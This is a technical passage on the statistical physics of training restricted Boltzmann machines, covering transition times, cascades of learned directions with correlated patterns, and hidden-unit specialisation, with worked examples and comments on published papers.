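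The remaining 6 degrees take longer to disappear. The data term contributes nothing to the perpendicular components, but after the transition the model term shrinks them. Near the end point they shrink at a rate of β m²(1 − m²), or 0.31 in this example, so they halve about every 2.2 time units.

Bachtis and colleagues trained such networks with 100 visible units at β = 1.3 and 1.4, and with 900 at β = 1.5. The weights grew exponentially at the predicted rate, which was not fitted to the curves, and then levelled off near √β. The agreement at 100 units is good evidence that the infinite-size formulas are usable at moderate sizes. Because the training data came from a distribution that the network can represent exactly, the results don't show whether the formulas also hold for real data.

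### Why the waiting time grows as log N

The time of the transition follows from setting U(t) = √N:

t = ( ½ ln N − ln U(0) ) / m²

With random initial weights, U(0) does not depend on N, because the N terms in the sum have random signs and the factor 1/√N compensates for their number. The target √N, however, grows with N. Geometrically, a random vector in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any given pattern, so the part along the pattern must grow from a share of roughly 1/√N. Because this growth is exponential, the time it takes increases only logarithmically with N. In the example, the transition comes at t = 6.9 for 100 units, 10.4 for 10,000 and 13.9 for a million.

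After the transition, the equation for w no longer contains N, so the weight takes about one time unit to come within 1% of its final value in any large network. The samples change during a smaller fraction of training in larger networks.

*Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) finds a similar division of time in a very different model, a network of two neurons that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. From small random starts, the time to escape a nearly symmetric early state grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the input dimension, while the descent that followed took almost the same time in every dimension. That network has no samples that could condense, so the logarithm comes from the random start. A logarithmic escape time is therefore not by itself a sign of a phase transition.

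### The growth rate as an eigenvalue

In the previous section, growth rates depended on the eigenvalues of the data's correlation matrix C, but here the rate is m², a number below 1. The two agree once we account for the factor 1/N.

The diagonal entries of C are 1 and the others are m²ξᵢξⱼ. Multiplying C by ξ shows that the pattern is an eigenvector with eigenvalue V = Nm² + 1 − m². Every perpendicular direction has eigenvalue 1 − m². For N = 900 and β = 1.4, these are 597 and 0.34. The linear growth law has rate sₕ²(V − sᵥ²), with sₕ² = 1/N for the hidden unit and sᵥ² = 1 for the visible ones:

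(Nm² + 1 − m² − 1)/N = m²(1 − 1/N)

In the example, this rate is 0.6627 instead of 0.6634. The perpendicular directions have a rate of −m²/N, or −0.0007, so in a finite network they shrink by about 0.6% before the transition.

The eigenvalue is large because all N units vary together, and the hidden unit's variance of 1/N brings the rate back to order 1. The paper's figure of the simulations uses both conventions. With ε as the learning rate, the exponent is m²εN in the caption and εm²t in the legend. The learning rates were 0.002 for 100 units and 0.00025 for 900, so εN was about the same in both, which is a natural choice if the caption's version is correct.

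A linear RBM trained on these data would stop at w² = 1 − 1/597, just below the critical point, and its samples would form a single elongated cloud with a variance of 597. With ±1 visible units, the network instead forms two clusters, and the distance between them accounts for nearly all of that variance.

### Binary hidden units

Replacing the Gaussian hidden unit with a single ±1 unit would remove the transition. Each visible unit would then have mean tanh(wᵢ) or −tanh(wᵢ), regardless of network size. In the infinite-size limit, any nonzero weight along the pattern would therefore produce two clusters, which would gradually move apart as the weight grew. The transition occurs with a Gaussian unit of variance 1/N because that unit stays near zero until many visible units push it in the same direction.

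Many binary units can have the same collective effect. Bachtis and colleagues use Nₕ = αN hidden units with identical weights and the energy

E = −(1/Nₕ) Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ Σₐ hₐ

The average of the hidden units, which settles at a value τ, takes over the role of h. The same steps as before give

dwᵢ/dt = ξᵢ m tanh( (m/Nₕ) Σⱼ ξⱼwⱼ ) − τ tanh(wᵢτ)

(The paper has an extra ξᵢ in front of the model term, which would make the term strengthen weights instead of weakening them wherever ξᵢ = −1.) When the weights are small, τ is zero, tanh x is close to x, and the weights along the pattern grow as exp(m²t/α).

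With 900 visible units and β = 1.4, the rate is 1.49 for 400 hidden units and 0.60 for 1,000. The rate falls because it is the eigenvalue Nm² divided by Nₕ, and this division comes from the factor 1/Nₕ in the energy. An RBM with an ordinary weight matrix and separate weights for every hidden unit lacks this factor, so its initial growth rate does not depend on the number of hidden units.

The transition also occurs at the same singular value as before. A weight matrix with entries wξᵢ/Nₕ has singular value w/√α, and τ becomes nonzero when this exceeds 1. For the Gaussian unit, rescaled to unit variance, the singular value is w, and the transition also occurs at 1.

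This does not require identical hidden weights. Bachtis and colleagues show that for any weight matrix with a single mode of strength ω, summing over ±1 hidden units gives the visible units an energy of about −½Nω²m² at small overlap m. The hidden direction drops out because its squared components add up to 1. No single hidden unit can carry a large share of that direction, however, or the approximation would fail even at very small overlaps. Accordingly, in the mean-field theory of Decelle and colleagues, individual weights are of order 1/N, and a hidden unit responds to its feature only when a number of visible units proportional to N align with its weights. For units with values 0 and 1, the critical singular value is 4 instead of 1, because the weights are four times as large.

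Unlike in the Gaussian case, the tanh in the data term saturates, so growth slows before the transition. With 400 hidden units, the data term at the transition is about 69% of what the exponential law assumes. The final weight is also larger than in the Gaussian case and has no simple formula. It solves m = tanh(w tanh(wm/α)), at which the samples again have the same overlap as the data. For 400 hidden units, the singular value ends at about 1.76, compared with 1.18 for the Gaussian unit, because saturated hidden units need stronger weights to produce the same effect.

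Simulations with 900 visible and 400, 700 or 1,000 hidden units confirm the early growth rates, again without fitting. In the run with 400 hidden units, the mode's visible direction first aligned with the pattern. The mode's singular value then grew exponentially, and the samples became magnetized when that value crossed 1.

### What the derivation assumes

Like the Curie-Weiss magnet, the network has a sharp transition only in the limit of infinite N. The calculation also treats training as continuous in time, which requires small learning steps. In the worked example, the fastest process is the final approach to √β, at a rate of about 2.4, so steps should be well below 0.4 time units, which is easy to satisfy. The initial weights must also be small. If q starts above 1, the samples are condensed along a random direction before any training. Decelle and Furtlehner describe a related problem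 in RBMs with many hidden units, where large random weights put the network in a spin-glass phase and samples get trapped around many configurations unrelated to the data.

Exact averages are a stronger assumption. The data term uses the true correlations of the Mattis model, which would take unlimited data to measure, and the model term assumes perfect samples at every moment. Tulinski and colleagues drop the second assumption in their spherical model by running the sampler alongside the weight updates. If the sampler is slower than a critical speed, training can end with samples that have no overlap with the data's main direction, even though perfect sampling would produce an overlap. An inexact model term can therefore change the result of training as well as the time of the transition.

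Finally, there are no biases, and the two clusters are equally large, which is rarely true of real data. The derivation also has only one direction to learn. With several directions of different strength, the weights along the weaker ones are still growing when the first transition happens.

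## What happens when the patterns in the data are correlated?

When the data contain two correlated patterns, an RBM first learns what the patterns have in common. Its samples form two clusters that reflect only this common part. Much later, each cluster splits in two, and the samples begin to resemble the individual patterns. Bachtis and colleagues derive this sequence for a construction that Tamarit and Curado introduced in 1991 for the Hopfield model. The derivation is short because the two-pattern problem reduces to two copies of the single-pattern problem.

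### Two patterns with a common part

The construction starts from two vectors, η¹ and η², that are nonzero on different units. The vector η¹ has random entries ±1 on a fraction (1+κ)/2 of the units and zeros elsewhere, and η² has random entries ±1 on the remaining fraction (1−κ)/2. The patterns are their sum and difference:

ξ¹ = η¹ + η², ξ² = η¹ − η²

With ten units and κ = 0.4, they could look like this:

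| | Units 1–7 | Units 8–10 |
|---|---|---|
| η¹ | + − + + − − + | 0 0 0 |
| η² | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | + − + |
| ξ¹ | + − + + − − + | + − + |
| ξ² | + − + + − − + | − + − |

The patterns match on seven units and differ on three, so their overlap, κ = (1/N) Σᵢ ξ¹ᵢξ²ᵢ, is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. The patterns are uncorrelated at κ = 0 and identical at κ = 1.

The data come from a Hopfield model that stores both patterns:

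p(v) ∝ exp( (β/2N) [ (Σᵢ ξ¹ᵢvᵢ)² + (Σᵢ ξ²ᵢvᵢ)² ] )

Write X for Σᵢ η¹ᵢvᵢ and Y for Σᵢ η²ᵢvᵢ. The two sums in the formula are then X + Y and X − Y, and their squares add up to 2X² + 2Y². This gives

p(v) ∝ exp(βX²/N) · exp(βY²/N)

X depends only on the units where the patterns agree, and Y only on the units where they disagree. The two groups of units are therefore independent, and each is a Mattis model of its own. Rewriting each factor in the standard Mattis form, with the size of the group in place of N, gives the agreeing units an inverse temperature of β(1+κ) and the disagreeing units one of β(1−κ). A Mattis model condenses when its inverse temperature exceeds 1, so with T = 1/β the data have three regimes:

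| Temperature of the data | Agreeing units | Disagreeing units | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| T above 1+κ | disordered | disordered | one |
| T between 1−κ and 1+κ | aligned with ±η¹ | disordered | two |
| T below 1−κ | aligned with ±η¹ | aligned with ±η² | four |

In the coldest regime, the two signs are independent. The four combinations are ξ¹, ξ² and their negatives, all equally likely. The rest of the derivation concerns this regime.

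### Patterns are not principal directions

Let r be the overlap of the agreeing units with η¹ in one of these clusters, and p the overlap of the disagreeing units with η². The Mattis equation gives both:

r = tanh(β(1+κ)r), p = tanh(β(1−κ)p)

To find the correlations, average vᵢvⱼ over the four clusters. If both units belong to the same group, their common sign cancels in the product. If they belong to different groups, the product is positive in two clusters and negative in the other two, and the average is zero. For any two different units, then,

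Cᵢⱼ = r²η¹ᵢη¹ⱼ + p²η²ᵢη²ⱼ

The eigenvectors in this formula are η¹, with an eigenvalue of about r²N(1+κ)/2, and η², with an eigenvalue of about p²N(1−κ)/2. The principal directions of the data are therefore half the sum and half the difference of the patterns.

The patterns cannot both be principal directions, because principal directions with different eigenvalues are perpendicular and the patterns have overlap κ. For 1,000 units with κ = 0.4 and T = 0.4, Cξ¹ is about 697η¹ + 221η², which is not a multiple of ξ¹. The data have a variance of 697 along η¹ but only 555 along ξ¹, even though one cluster is centred on ξ¹ and none on η¹. Gradient training responds to variance, so it starts with η¹, a direction in which no data vector points.

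### Growth rates and transition times

The RBM has two Gaussian hidden units of variance 1/N, with weight vectors w¹ and w². Both follow the same equation as a single hidden unit:

dwᵃ/dt = (1/N)(C − M)wᵃ

As before, M contains the correlations of the model's samples and has no effect until the samples condense. Write each weight vector as wᵃ = Aₐη¹ + Bₐη², plus a small remainder. Multiplying by C/N then gives

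dAₐ/dt = r² · (1+κ)/2 · Aₐ, dBₐ/dt = p² · (1−κ)/2 · Bₐ

The paper's figure caption gives the rate for η¹ twice, but the same plot in the conference slides of Bachtis and colleagues has the correct second rate. The rate for η¹ is the larger one whenever κ is positive. More units carry that direction, and they are better ordered, since r is larger than p.

For the transition we need the distribution of the visible units. While the components along η² are negligible, it is

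p(v) ∝ exp( (A₁² + A₂²)X²/2N )

The sum appears because each hidden unit contributes its own square. This is a Mattis model on N(1+κ)/2 units, and it reaches its critical point when

(1+κ)/2 · (A₁² + A₂²) = 1

Let zₐ be the projection of hidden unit a's initial weights onto the unit vector along η¹. Inserting the exponential growth turns the condition into (z₁² + z₂²) exp(r²(1+κ)t)/N = 1, so

t_I = ( ln N − ln(z₁² + z₂²) ) / ( r²(1+κ) )

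The paper's printed condition instead adds the squares of hidden unit 1's projections onto η¹ and η², and its appendix counts a single hidden unit. To check the sum over both units, consider a network that matches the data. It can have weights √β ξ¹ and √β ξ², so A₁ = A₂ = √β. Summing over both units then gives β(1+κ) = 1, which is exactly where the data's own agreeing units condense. Counting one hidden unit would give β(1+κ) = 2.

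The same steps for η² give

t_II = ( ln N − ln(z̃₁² + z̃₂²) ) / ( p²(1−κ) )

where z̃ₐ is the initial projection onto the unit vector along η². This holds exactly for the symmetric start that Bachtis and colleagues analyse, in which the two hidden units have equal components along η¹ and opposite components along η². The cross terms between X and Y then cancel, and the model's distribution splits into the same two independent groups as the data's.

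With a random start, the cross terms do not cancel, but training removes them after t_I. They make the two groups of units correlated in the model's samples. The data contain no such correlation, so the model term reduces it. Only the part of (B₁, B₂) perpendicular to (A₁, A₂) remains, and it continues to grow at the same rate as before. With two hidden units, typically half of the squared weight remains, which delays the second transition by ln 2/(p²(1−κ)). A network with only one hidden unit would have no perpendicular part, so it would stop at two clusters.

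### A worked example

For κ = 0.4 and T = 0.4, the temperature is below 1 − κ = 0.6. The inverse temperatures of the two groups are 3.5 and 1.5, so r = 0.998 and p = 0.859. The growth rates are 0.697 along η¹ and 0.221 along η².

With 1,000 units and a symmetric start in which all four projections have size 0.1, t_I = 7.8 and t_II = 24.5. Their ratio of 3.2 is the ratio of the rates, because the starting values are equal. In the table, the strength of a direction is its singular value, scaled so that the transition occurs at 1. The overlaps include only the units that carry the direction.

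| Time | Strength, η¹ | Strength, η² | Overlap with η¹ | Overlap with η² | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 | one |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.014 | 0 | 0 | one |
| 7.8 | 1 | 0.025 | 0 | 0 | splitting |
| 10 | 1.43 | 0.041 | 0.96 | 0 | two |
| 20 | 1.69 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0 | two |
| 24.5 | 1.73 | 1 | 0.99 | 0 | splitting |
| 27 | 1.75 | 1.19 | 1.00 | 0.82 | four |
| End | 1.87 | 1.22 | 1.00 | 0.86 | four |

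At the first transition, the weights along η² have only 2.5% of the strength required for the second. They grow about fortyfold between the transitions, but the samples hardly change for most of that time.

How far apart the transitions are depends strongly on the data:

| κ | T | Rate along η¹ | Rate along η² | t_II / t_I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 1.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 3.2 |
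| 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 9.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.046 | 21 |

Very similar patterns take a long time to tell apart because few units distinguish them. Noise can have the same effect. At T = 0.55, for example, the data are just below the temperature at which their four clusters merge into two, so p is small and the signal along η² is weak.

Bachtis and colleagues simulated such a case. The weights grew first along ξ¹ + ξ² and later along ξ¹ − ξ², at rates that matched the predictions without fitting. In a second comparison, they adjusted only the initial projections, and the singular values of the weight matrix crossed 1 at the predicted transition times.

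### From one minimum to two to four

The free energy shows how the clusters form. For this network it is a function f(h₁, h₂) of the two hidden values, defined so that their probability is proportional to exp(−N f). Each minimum of f is a cluster. With the symmetric start we have A₁ = A₂ = A and B₁ = −B₂ = B, and f takes a simple form in the rotated coordinates a = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and b = (h₁ − h₂)/√2. Up to a constant,

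f = a²/2 − (1+κ)/2 · ln cosh(√2 A a) + b²/2 − (1−κ)/2 · ln cosh(√2 B b)

The curvature at the origin is 1 − (1+κ)A² along a and 1 − (1−κ)B² along b. Both are positive at the start of training, and the origin is the only minimum.

At t_I the curvature along a changes sign, and the origin becomes a saddle point between two minima on the line h₁ = h₂. These minima move outwards while the curvature along b stays positive but gradually decreases. At t_II the curvature along b changes sign too. Because f is the sum of a function of a and a function of b, this happens at both minima at once. Each becomes a saddle point between two new minima, and the origin becomes a maximum.

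In the paper's simulation, the free energy developed in this order. By the end of training, its four minima coincided with the data projected onto the same plane.

The barriers between clusters differ greatly in height. In the trained network of the worked example, moving from the ξ¹ cluster to the ξ² cluster means flipping the 300 units on which the two patterns disagree, and crossing a saddle point where the probability is lower by a factor of about exp(35). Moving from ξ¹ to −ξ² means flipping the 700 units on which they agree, and the factor is about exp(740). The trained distribution therefore reflects the order of learning, since the clusters that separated last are the easiest to move between.

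### Samples between the transitions

At t = 10 in the worked example, a sample matches η¹ or −η¹ on 98% of the agreeing units and has random values on the other 300. Its overlap is 0.67 with both ξ¹ and ξ², or −0.67 with both. A data vector from the ξ¹ cluster has an overlap of 0.96 with ξ¹ and 0.44 with ξ². The model's samples at this stage are halfway between the patterns, and you could not tell from any number of them that there are two patterns.

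Bachtis and colleagues describe the model as learning the centre of mass first and refining it later. Here the centre of mass is η¹, the average of the two patterns. Learning η¹ raises the average log-likelihood of a data vector by about 480, and learning η² adds about 130. Stopping training on the plateau would therefore achieve nearly four fifths of the possible improvement, but the model would be unable to generate either pattern.

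### Why the final weights are fixed only up to a rotation

At the end of training, the weights satisfy

w¹ᵢw¹ⱼ + w²ᵢw²ⱼ = β(ξ¹ᵢξ¹ⱼ + ξ²ᵢξ²ⱼ) = 2β(η¹ᵢη¹ⱼ + η²ᵢη²ⱼ)

In one solution, each hidden unit represents one pattern, with weights √β ξ¹ and √β ξ². (The paper omits the factor √β.) In another, each represents one principal direction, with weights √(2β) η¹ and √(2β) η². Any rotation between the two solutions is equally good because, for each pair of inputs, it leaves the product of their weights, summed over the hidden units, unchanged.

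The initial weights determine which solution training reaches. Before t_I, A₁ and A₂ grow by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change, and the surviving part of (B₁, B₂) is perpendicular to (A₁, A₂). The hidden units learn the patterns separately only if |A₁| and |A₂| happen to be equal. Bachtis and colleagues often found hidden units in their simulations that were not aligned with the patterns, which they attribute to not forcing the weights to be binary. This explanation works because a mixture of ξ¹ and ξ² has different magnitudes on the units where the patterns agree and the units where they disagree, so requiring equal magnitudes everywhere would leave only the patterns and their negatives.

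The singular value decomposition returns η¹ and η² from any of these solutions, because the two directions have different strengths. Finding the patterns requires looking at where the samples cluster.

### Does the cascade depend on separate units?

Because η¹ and η² occupy different units, condensation along η¹ leaves the disagreeing units unchanged. They still respond fully to small inputs, and growth along η² continues at the same rate. Bachtis and colleagues call the extension to a larger finite number of patterns straightforward, but the separation into different units does not carry over to that case.

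For any two patterns of ±1 entries, the sum and difference involve separate sets of units, because the difference is zero wherever the patterns agree and the sum is zero wherever they disagree. The sum of three patterns is never zero, because it is ±3 where all three agree and ±1 where one differs. If the data cluster equally around three patterns with equal overlaps, the first direction therefore involves every unit, including those needed later to distinguish the patterns. Once the samples condense, a unit with mean μ responds to a small input only 1 − μ² times as strongly as before, so the weights along later directions must be larger to compensate.

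For clean data this is a small correction. If the data are exact copies of the three patterns and their negatives, matching the data along the first direction gives the dissenting units a mean of ±1/3. They respond 8/9 as strongly, so the squared weights must be 12.5% larger, which takes little extra time because the weights grow exponentially. A more serious difference is that the remaining two directions have equal eigenvalues. Each cluster then has to split into three at once, and in mean-field theory a threefold split usually happens with a jump, as in the three-state Potts model. Unequal overlaps would separate the eigenvalues and could restore a sequence of twofold splits, but the two-pattern calculation is not enough to determine whether they do.

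When the directions share all their units, a later transition may not happen at all. Decelle and colleagues analyse an RBM whose modes have independent random entries on every unit. With Gaussian entries, a mode of strength w can be condensed only if

w²(1 − q)(1 − q̄) = 1

where q and q̄ are the average squared magnetizations of the units in the two layers. The strongest mode condenses first and holds (1 − q)(1 − q̄) at 1/w² for its own w. A weaker mode multiplies the same number by a smaller w², gets a result below 1 and stays uncondensed, however far it is above the original threshold. The weights then contain two learned directions while the samples show one.

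The outcome depends on the distribution of the entries. With ±1 or uniformly distributed entries, which have lighter tails than a Gaussian, clusters along weaker modes can persist as local optima alongside those of the strongest mode. With Laplace-distributed entries, which have heavier tails, the strongest mode alone can be unstable, and one has to consider combinations of modes. A combination of n modes gives 2ⁿ clusters, because each mode can have either sign. The four clusters of the two-pattern model come from such a combination, which is stable because the two modes do not compete for units.

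Tulinski and colleagues find that competition resolves differently in their spherical model, where it is unavoidable because all directions share one fixed total length. In the condensed phase of the trained model, the leading eigenvalues of the coupling matrix merge at a common value, and the samples can condense along several directions at once. Gaussian modes in an RBM could do the same, since two modes of equal strength can satisfy the condition above together. In such models, the samples begin to condense along a new direction when it becomes as strong as the strongest one, so a fixed threshold no longer predicts when this happens.

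Equal eigenvalues also remove the separation in time. At κ = 0 the two-pattern model has r = p and equal growth rates, so the gap between t_I and t_II depends only on the initial weights and no longer grows with ln N. The patterns can then serve as principal directions. Small correlations change little in practice. With κ = 0.05 and the same starting values as in the worked example, the transitions occur at times 10.5 and 11.8, too close for a clear plateau between them.

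For any fixed number of patterns, the table of their mutual overlaps gives a first indication of the order. With two patterns, its eigenvalues are 1+κ and 1−κ, the two temperatures at which the data themselves condense. *Modeling Structured Data Learning with Restricted Boltzmann Machines in the Teacher-Student Setting* (2024) finds a related rule for the amount of data needed. There one RBM, the teacher, generates the data and another, the student, infers the teacher's patterns. Learning begins at a data load of

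α = 1/( (β*β)² λ )

where β* and β are the inverse temperatures of teacher and student, and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the overlap table multiplied by the correlation matrix of the teacher's hidden units. For uncorrelated patterns λ is 1, however many there are. Positive overlap between two patterns raises λ, so the student needs less data to begin learning. The number of hidden units in the student has no effect on this onset, though it does matter for what follows: in a two-unit student, Thériault reports, both units first settle on one shared configuration and separate only when there are more data.

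## Do hidden units emerge one at a time?

Hidden units generally do not emerge one at a time. In the cascade, the network learns a sequence of directions, and all the hidden units take part in learning each one. Whether a single unit also specialises in one pattern depends on the type of hidden unit, the structure of the data and the amount of data.

The growth law already separates the two claims. While the weights are small, the weight vector of hidden unit a is

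wₐ(t) = Σₖ zₖₐ exp(rₖt) uₖ

Here uₖ is the k-th principal direction, rₖ its growth rate and zₖₐ the unit's initial component along it. The growth rate depends on the direction but not on the unit, so all units turn towards the strongest direction together, some pointing along it and some against it. The initial components determine only each vector's length and sign. In the two-pattern example of the previous section, the rates are 0.697 and 0.221. Even a unit that started with ten times as much weight along the second direction as along the first would have equal amounts of both after 4.8 time units, well before the first transition at 7.8.

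### When two units become different

The network in that example has two hidden units, so we can follow the angle between their weight vectors. The table is for the symmetric start and uses only the components along η¹ and η².

| Time | Angle between the two units | Clusters in the samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | one |
| 5 | 11° | one |
| 7.8 | 3° | splitting |
| 10 | 3° | two |
| 20 | 25° | two |
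| 24.5 | 60° | splitting |
| End | 66° | four |

When the samples first split, the two units are nearly identical, and one unit with a longer weight vector could replace them. They separate as the weights along η² grow, mostly before the second transition. At t = 20 the units already differ by 25 degrees, but the samples still form only two clusters. From this starting point, each unit ends up aligned with a different pattern, so the cosine of the final angle between the units is 0.4, the overlap of the two patterns.

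A random start almost never gives that result. Suppose the second unit's initial component along η¹ is −0.3 times the first unit's. Until the components along η² have grown, the second unit is a smaller copy of the first with the opposite sign. After training on the same samples as with the symmetric start, one unit has a cosine of 0.93 with ξ¹ and 0.72 with ξ², and the other has 0.15 and −0.85. Both directions have emerged in order, but neither unit has specialised in a pattern.

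### Why units move apart

Swapping two hidden units along with their weights leaves the distribution of the samples unchanged. If the two units have identical weights, the swap also leaves the weight matrix unchanged. Once the weights differ, the swap gives a second, equivalent network, and training has produced only one of the two. Physicists call this permutation symmetry breaking.

The push that separates the units comes from the model term. Xu, Krzakala and Zdeborová (2025), in *Learning with Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, derive it for networks with a few hidden units and very many visible ones. In this limit, they prove, the model term depends only on the hidden units and on the overlaps between their weight vectors, so nobody has to sample the visible layer. Take two ±1 hidden units without biases, connected to the visible units by weights wᵢₐ/√N, and let Q = (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ₁wᵢ₂ be the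 overlap of their weight vectors. In the model, the two hidden units then have the distribution

p(h₁, h₂) ∝ exp(Qh₁h₂)

The average of h₁h₂ is tanh(Q), and what the gradient subtracts from the first weight vector is proportional to

w₁ + tanh(Q) w₂

Training removes some of w₂ from w₁ if their overlap is positive and adds some if it is negative, which pushes the overlap toward zero in both cases. But Q is a product of two small numbers at the start, so this push is negligible next to the exponential growth, and the units align first and repel later. *'Place-cell' emergence and learning of invariant data with restricted Boltzmann machines* contains the same term, with Q in place of tanh(Q), because it expands the gradient for small weights.

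Repulsion doesn't determine where the units stop. Gaussian hidden units can stop at any rotation of the final weights, but with binary units the rotation can be less arbitrary.

### Stages in the amount of data

The most detailed account of specialisation comes from the teacher-student setting of the previous section. In this work, the student samples its weights from the posterior distribution instead of following the likelihood gradient. The posterior gives each set of weights a probability proportional to its prior times the likelihood of the data. The theory describes the student after learning has finished, as a function of the data load α, and does not include training time.

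The teacher's patterns are also much weaker than those in the cascade. Each weight is of order 1/√N, so a single pattern at β* = 1 raises the variance of the data along it from 1 to 2, compared with a variance of several hundred in the earlier examples. This is why the number of data vectors matters so much here.

*Modeling Structured Data Learning with Restricted Boltzmann Machines in the Teacher-Student Setting* tracks the outcome with three tables of overlaps, its order parameters:

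- m contains the average overlap of each teacher pattern with each student unit.
- q compares two students drawn independently from the same posterior, unit by unit. A positive q means that students with the same data arrive at similar weights.
- s contains the overlaps between different units of one student.

A student can have q above zero while m is zero, which means its weights are reproducible but unrelated to the teacher's. This can happen when the student's temperature is lower than the teacher's.

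Hou (2019), in *Minimal model of permutation symmetry in unsupervised learning*, analysed a teacher and a student with two hidden units each. When the teacher's patterns are correlated, there are three stages of successful learning, separated by continuous transitions:

| Data load | The student's two units | Signature in m and q |
|---|---|---|
| Below the first threshold | unrelated to the teacher | both zero |
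| First to second threshold | coincide | all entries of m equal, all entries of q equal |
| Second to third threshold | differ from each other, but match both patterns equally well | entries of m still equal, q larger on the diagonal |
| Above the third threshold | each matches its own teacher pattern | m larger on the diagonal |

In the middle stage, the units can differ from each other without distinguishing between the two patterns. For example, of the positions where the patterns disagree, one unit could match ξ¹ on half and ξ² on the other half, while the second unit does the reverse. Each unit would then overlap equally with both patterns, but the two units would disagree on all of these positions.

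With uncorrelated patterns, learning goes straight to the one-to-one stage. The patterns have no common part for the units to share.

The first threshold is the onset of learning given in the previous section. For two patterns with overlap κ, the 2024 paper's formula for λ reduces to (1+κ)(1+tanh(β*²κ)). With κ = 0.3 and both temperatures at 1, learning begins at a load of 0.60, compared with 1 for uncorrelated patterns. With three patterns that all overlap by 0.3, it begins at 0.36.

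Hou gave a partly rigorous proof, for small models, that the number of student units does not affect this threshold, and the later paper extends the result to any finite number. The reason is visible in the equation for m near the onset, where all overlaps are small:

m = α(β*β)² S m

S is the matrix with largest eigenvalue λ, and each column of m belongs to one student unit. Each column must satisfy the same equation on its own, so adding units adds columns but doesn't change the load at which a nonzero solution appears.

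The later thresholds, which involve interactions between hidden units, are less certain. In the theory, a student with three hidden units reaches the second stage with less data than a student with two. Simulations with 512 visible units agree well with the two-unit predictions but disagree with the three-unit predictions beyond the onset of learning. The third threshold rises with the correlation between the patterns, since similar patterns are harder to tell apart. When teacher and student have three hidden units each, the theory predicts that stronger correlation can noticeably reduce the student's overlap with the teacher, but the simulations show no significant drop.

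The table orders the stages by data load, and they only partly match the stages of training. The paper notes that an RBM's weight matrix has a single mode after the first transition in training, as it does when the units coincide, and that the second transition resembles the one at which the units separate. The comparison holds for the number of directions learned. But a student whose data load lies between the first two thresholds keeps its units together however long it runs, whereas in gradient training with ample data the units stay together only temporarily. It is also unclear whether the last stage has a counterpart in training on real data, where there is no teacher for the units to match. The theory further assumes that both networks have a small, fixed number of hidden units, while practical RBMs often have as many hidden units as visible ones.

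### What surplus units do

If the student has more units than the teacher and the teacher's patterns are uncorrelated, Thériault finds that some student units match the teacher's patterns one to one and the rest match none. In a competing solution, two student units share one teacher pattern, each with a smaller overlap. The theory favours the one-to-one solution. In simulations with two binary-weight student units and a single teacher pattern, low-temperature runs always reached it, even from random starting weights. Near the onset of learning, the simulations jumped back and forth between the two solutions. Students with real-valued weights usually reached the one-to-one solution too, but could get stuck near the shared one if the learning rate fell too quickly.

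Which student units learn the teacher's patterns depends partly on their starting weights. Thériault trained a student with eight units on data from a four-unit teacher, kept the four units with the longest weight vectors after training, and reset them to their starting weights. When trained again on their own, these four learned faster at first than four new random units, but the lead later shrank to zero. The four kept units had little initial overlap with the teacher's patterns, so they had not started close to them. When the teacher's patterns had a correlation of 0.05, the largest lead was smaller.

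### One unit per signal

Xu and colleagues study RBMs trained by maximizing the likelihood. They argue that posterior sampling, which is not how people train RBMs, can lead to qualitatively different predictions. In their experiments, each data vector is the sum of r fixed signals, each multiplied by a random sign and a strength, plus Gaussian noise. The RBM has k hidden units.

Under some symmetry conditions, and assuming that the algorithm they use in the proof converges, they show that the likelihood has a stationary point at which different units align with different signals and the weight vectors are perpendicular. With more units than signals, r units take one signal each and the remaining k − r contain only noise. With fewer units, each takes one signal and the other r − k signals remain unlearned. (The paper's sentence about surplus units exchanges k and r, but its definitions make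 the intended reading clear.)

A stationary point is only a place where training could stop. Xu and colleagues conjecture that this one is the best possible solution, but their proof covers only one unit and one signal. The experiments are encouraging when the signals are strong. An RBM with three units, trained by contrastive divergence on two equally strong signals, aligned with both, and its weight vectors stayed perpendicular. With ten units and ten signals, gradient training did about as well as predicted for a single signal when the signals were strong, but worse when they were weak, apparently because it ended at other stationary points.

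A singular value decomposition of the data could not separate two equally strong signals, because it recovers only the plane they span. The ±1 hidden units can separate them because they can use more than the variance. For a hidden unit with input x, the log-likelihood includes the terms x²/2 − x⁴/12, which rise with the average square of x and fall with its average fourth power. In the noise-free part of the data, with signals of strength 1, x is always ±1 along a signal, so both averages are 1. Along the diagonal between two signals, x is 0 half the time and ±√2 otherwise, so the average square is still 1 but the average fourth power is 2. The log-likelihood is therefore higher when the units point along the signals.

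These signals, however, differ from the patterns of the previous section. Each cluster in the data is centred on a sum of the signals with one choice of signs, so two signals give four clusters, none of them centred on a signal. The signals correspond to η¹ and η², and a unit that aligns with one of them still does not represent a cluster.

This setting comes closest to hidden units emerging one at a time when the signals have different strengths. In a run with three signals of strength 2, 2.5 and 3, Xu and colleagues measured the distance from each signal to the nearest weight vector. The distances fell one after another, and the total error fell in steps. The directions emerged in sequence, and because each ended up with its own unit, specialised units did too.

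### Units that specialise in a place

On data with a spatial symmetry, single units and modes can look completely different. The place-cell paper trains RBMs on configurations of 100 binary units arranged in a ring, where each unit tends to agree with its two neighbours:

p(v) ∝ exp( β Σᵢ vᵢvᵢ₊₁ )

No position on the ring is special, so the strongest principal direction has equal entries everywhere, and the next ones are waves that go around the ring once, twice and so on. A single hidden unit's weights, however, form a peak around one position and are close to zero elsewhere, rather than being equal as one might expect. The position of the peak depends on the starting weights, and the peak is wider when the data are correlated over longer distances. The paper compares such units to place cells, the neurons in an animal's hippocampus that fire when the animal is in a particular location.

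The growth law does not rule this out, because the leading eigenvalues are close together. At β = 1 they are 7.39 for the uniform direction, 7.02 for the two waves that go around once and 6.10 for the two that go around twice. The uniform direction grows only a little more than the others before the weights are large enough for nonlinear terms to matter.

For weak correlations, the paper derives an equation that includes these terms. With rescaled weights and time, and a single hidden unit, it is

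dwᵢ/dt = wᵢ₊₁ + wᵢ₋₁ − wᵢ Σₖ wₖ² + wᵢ³

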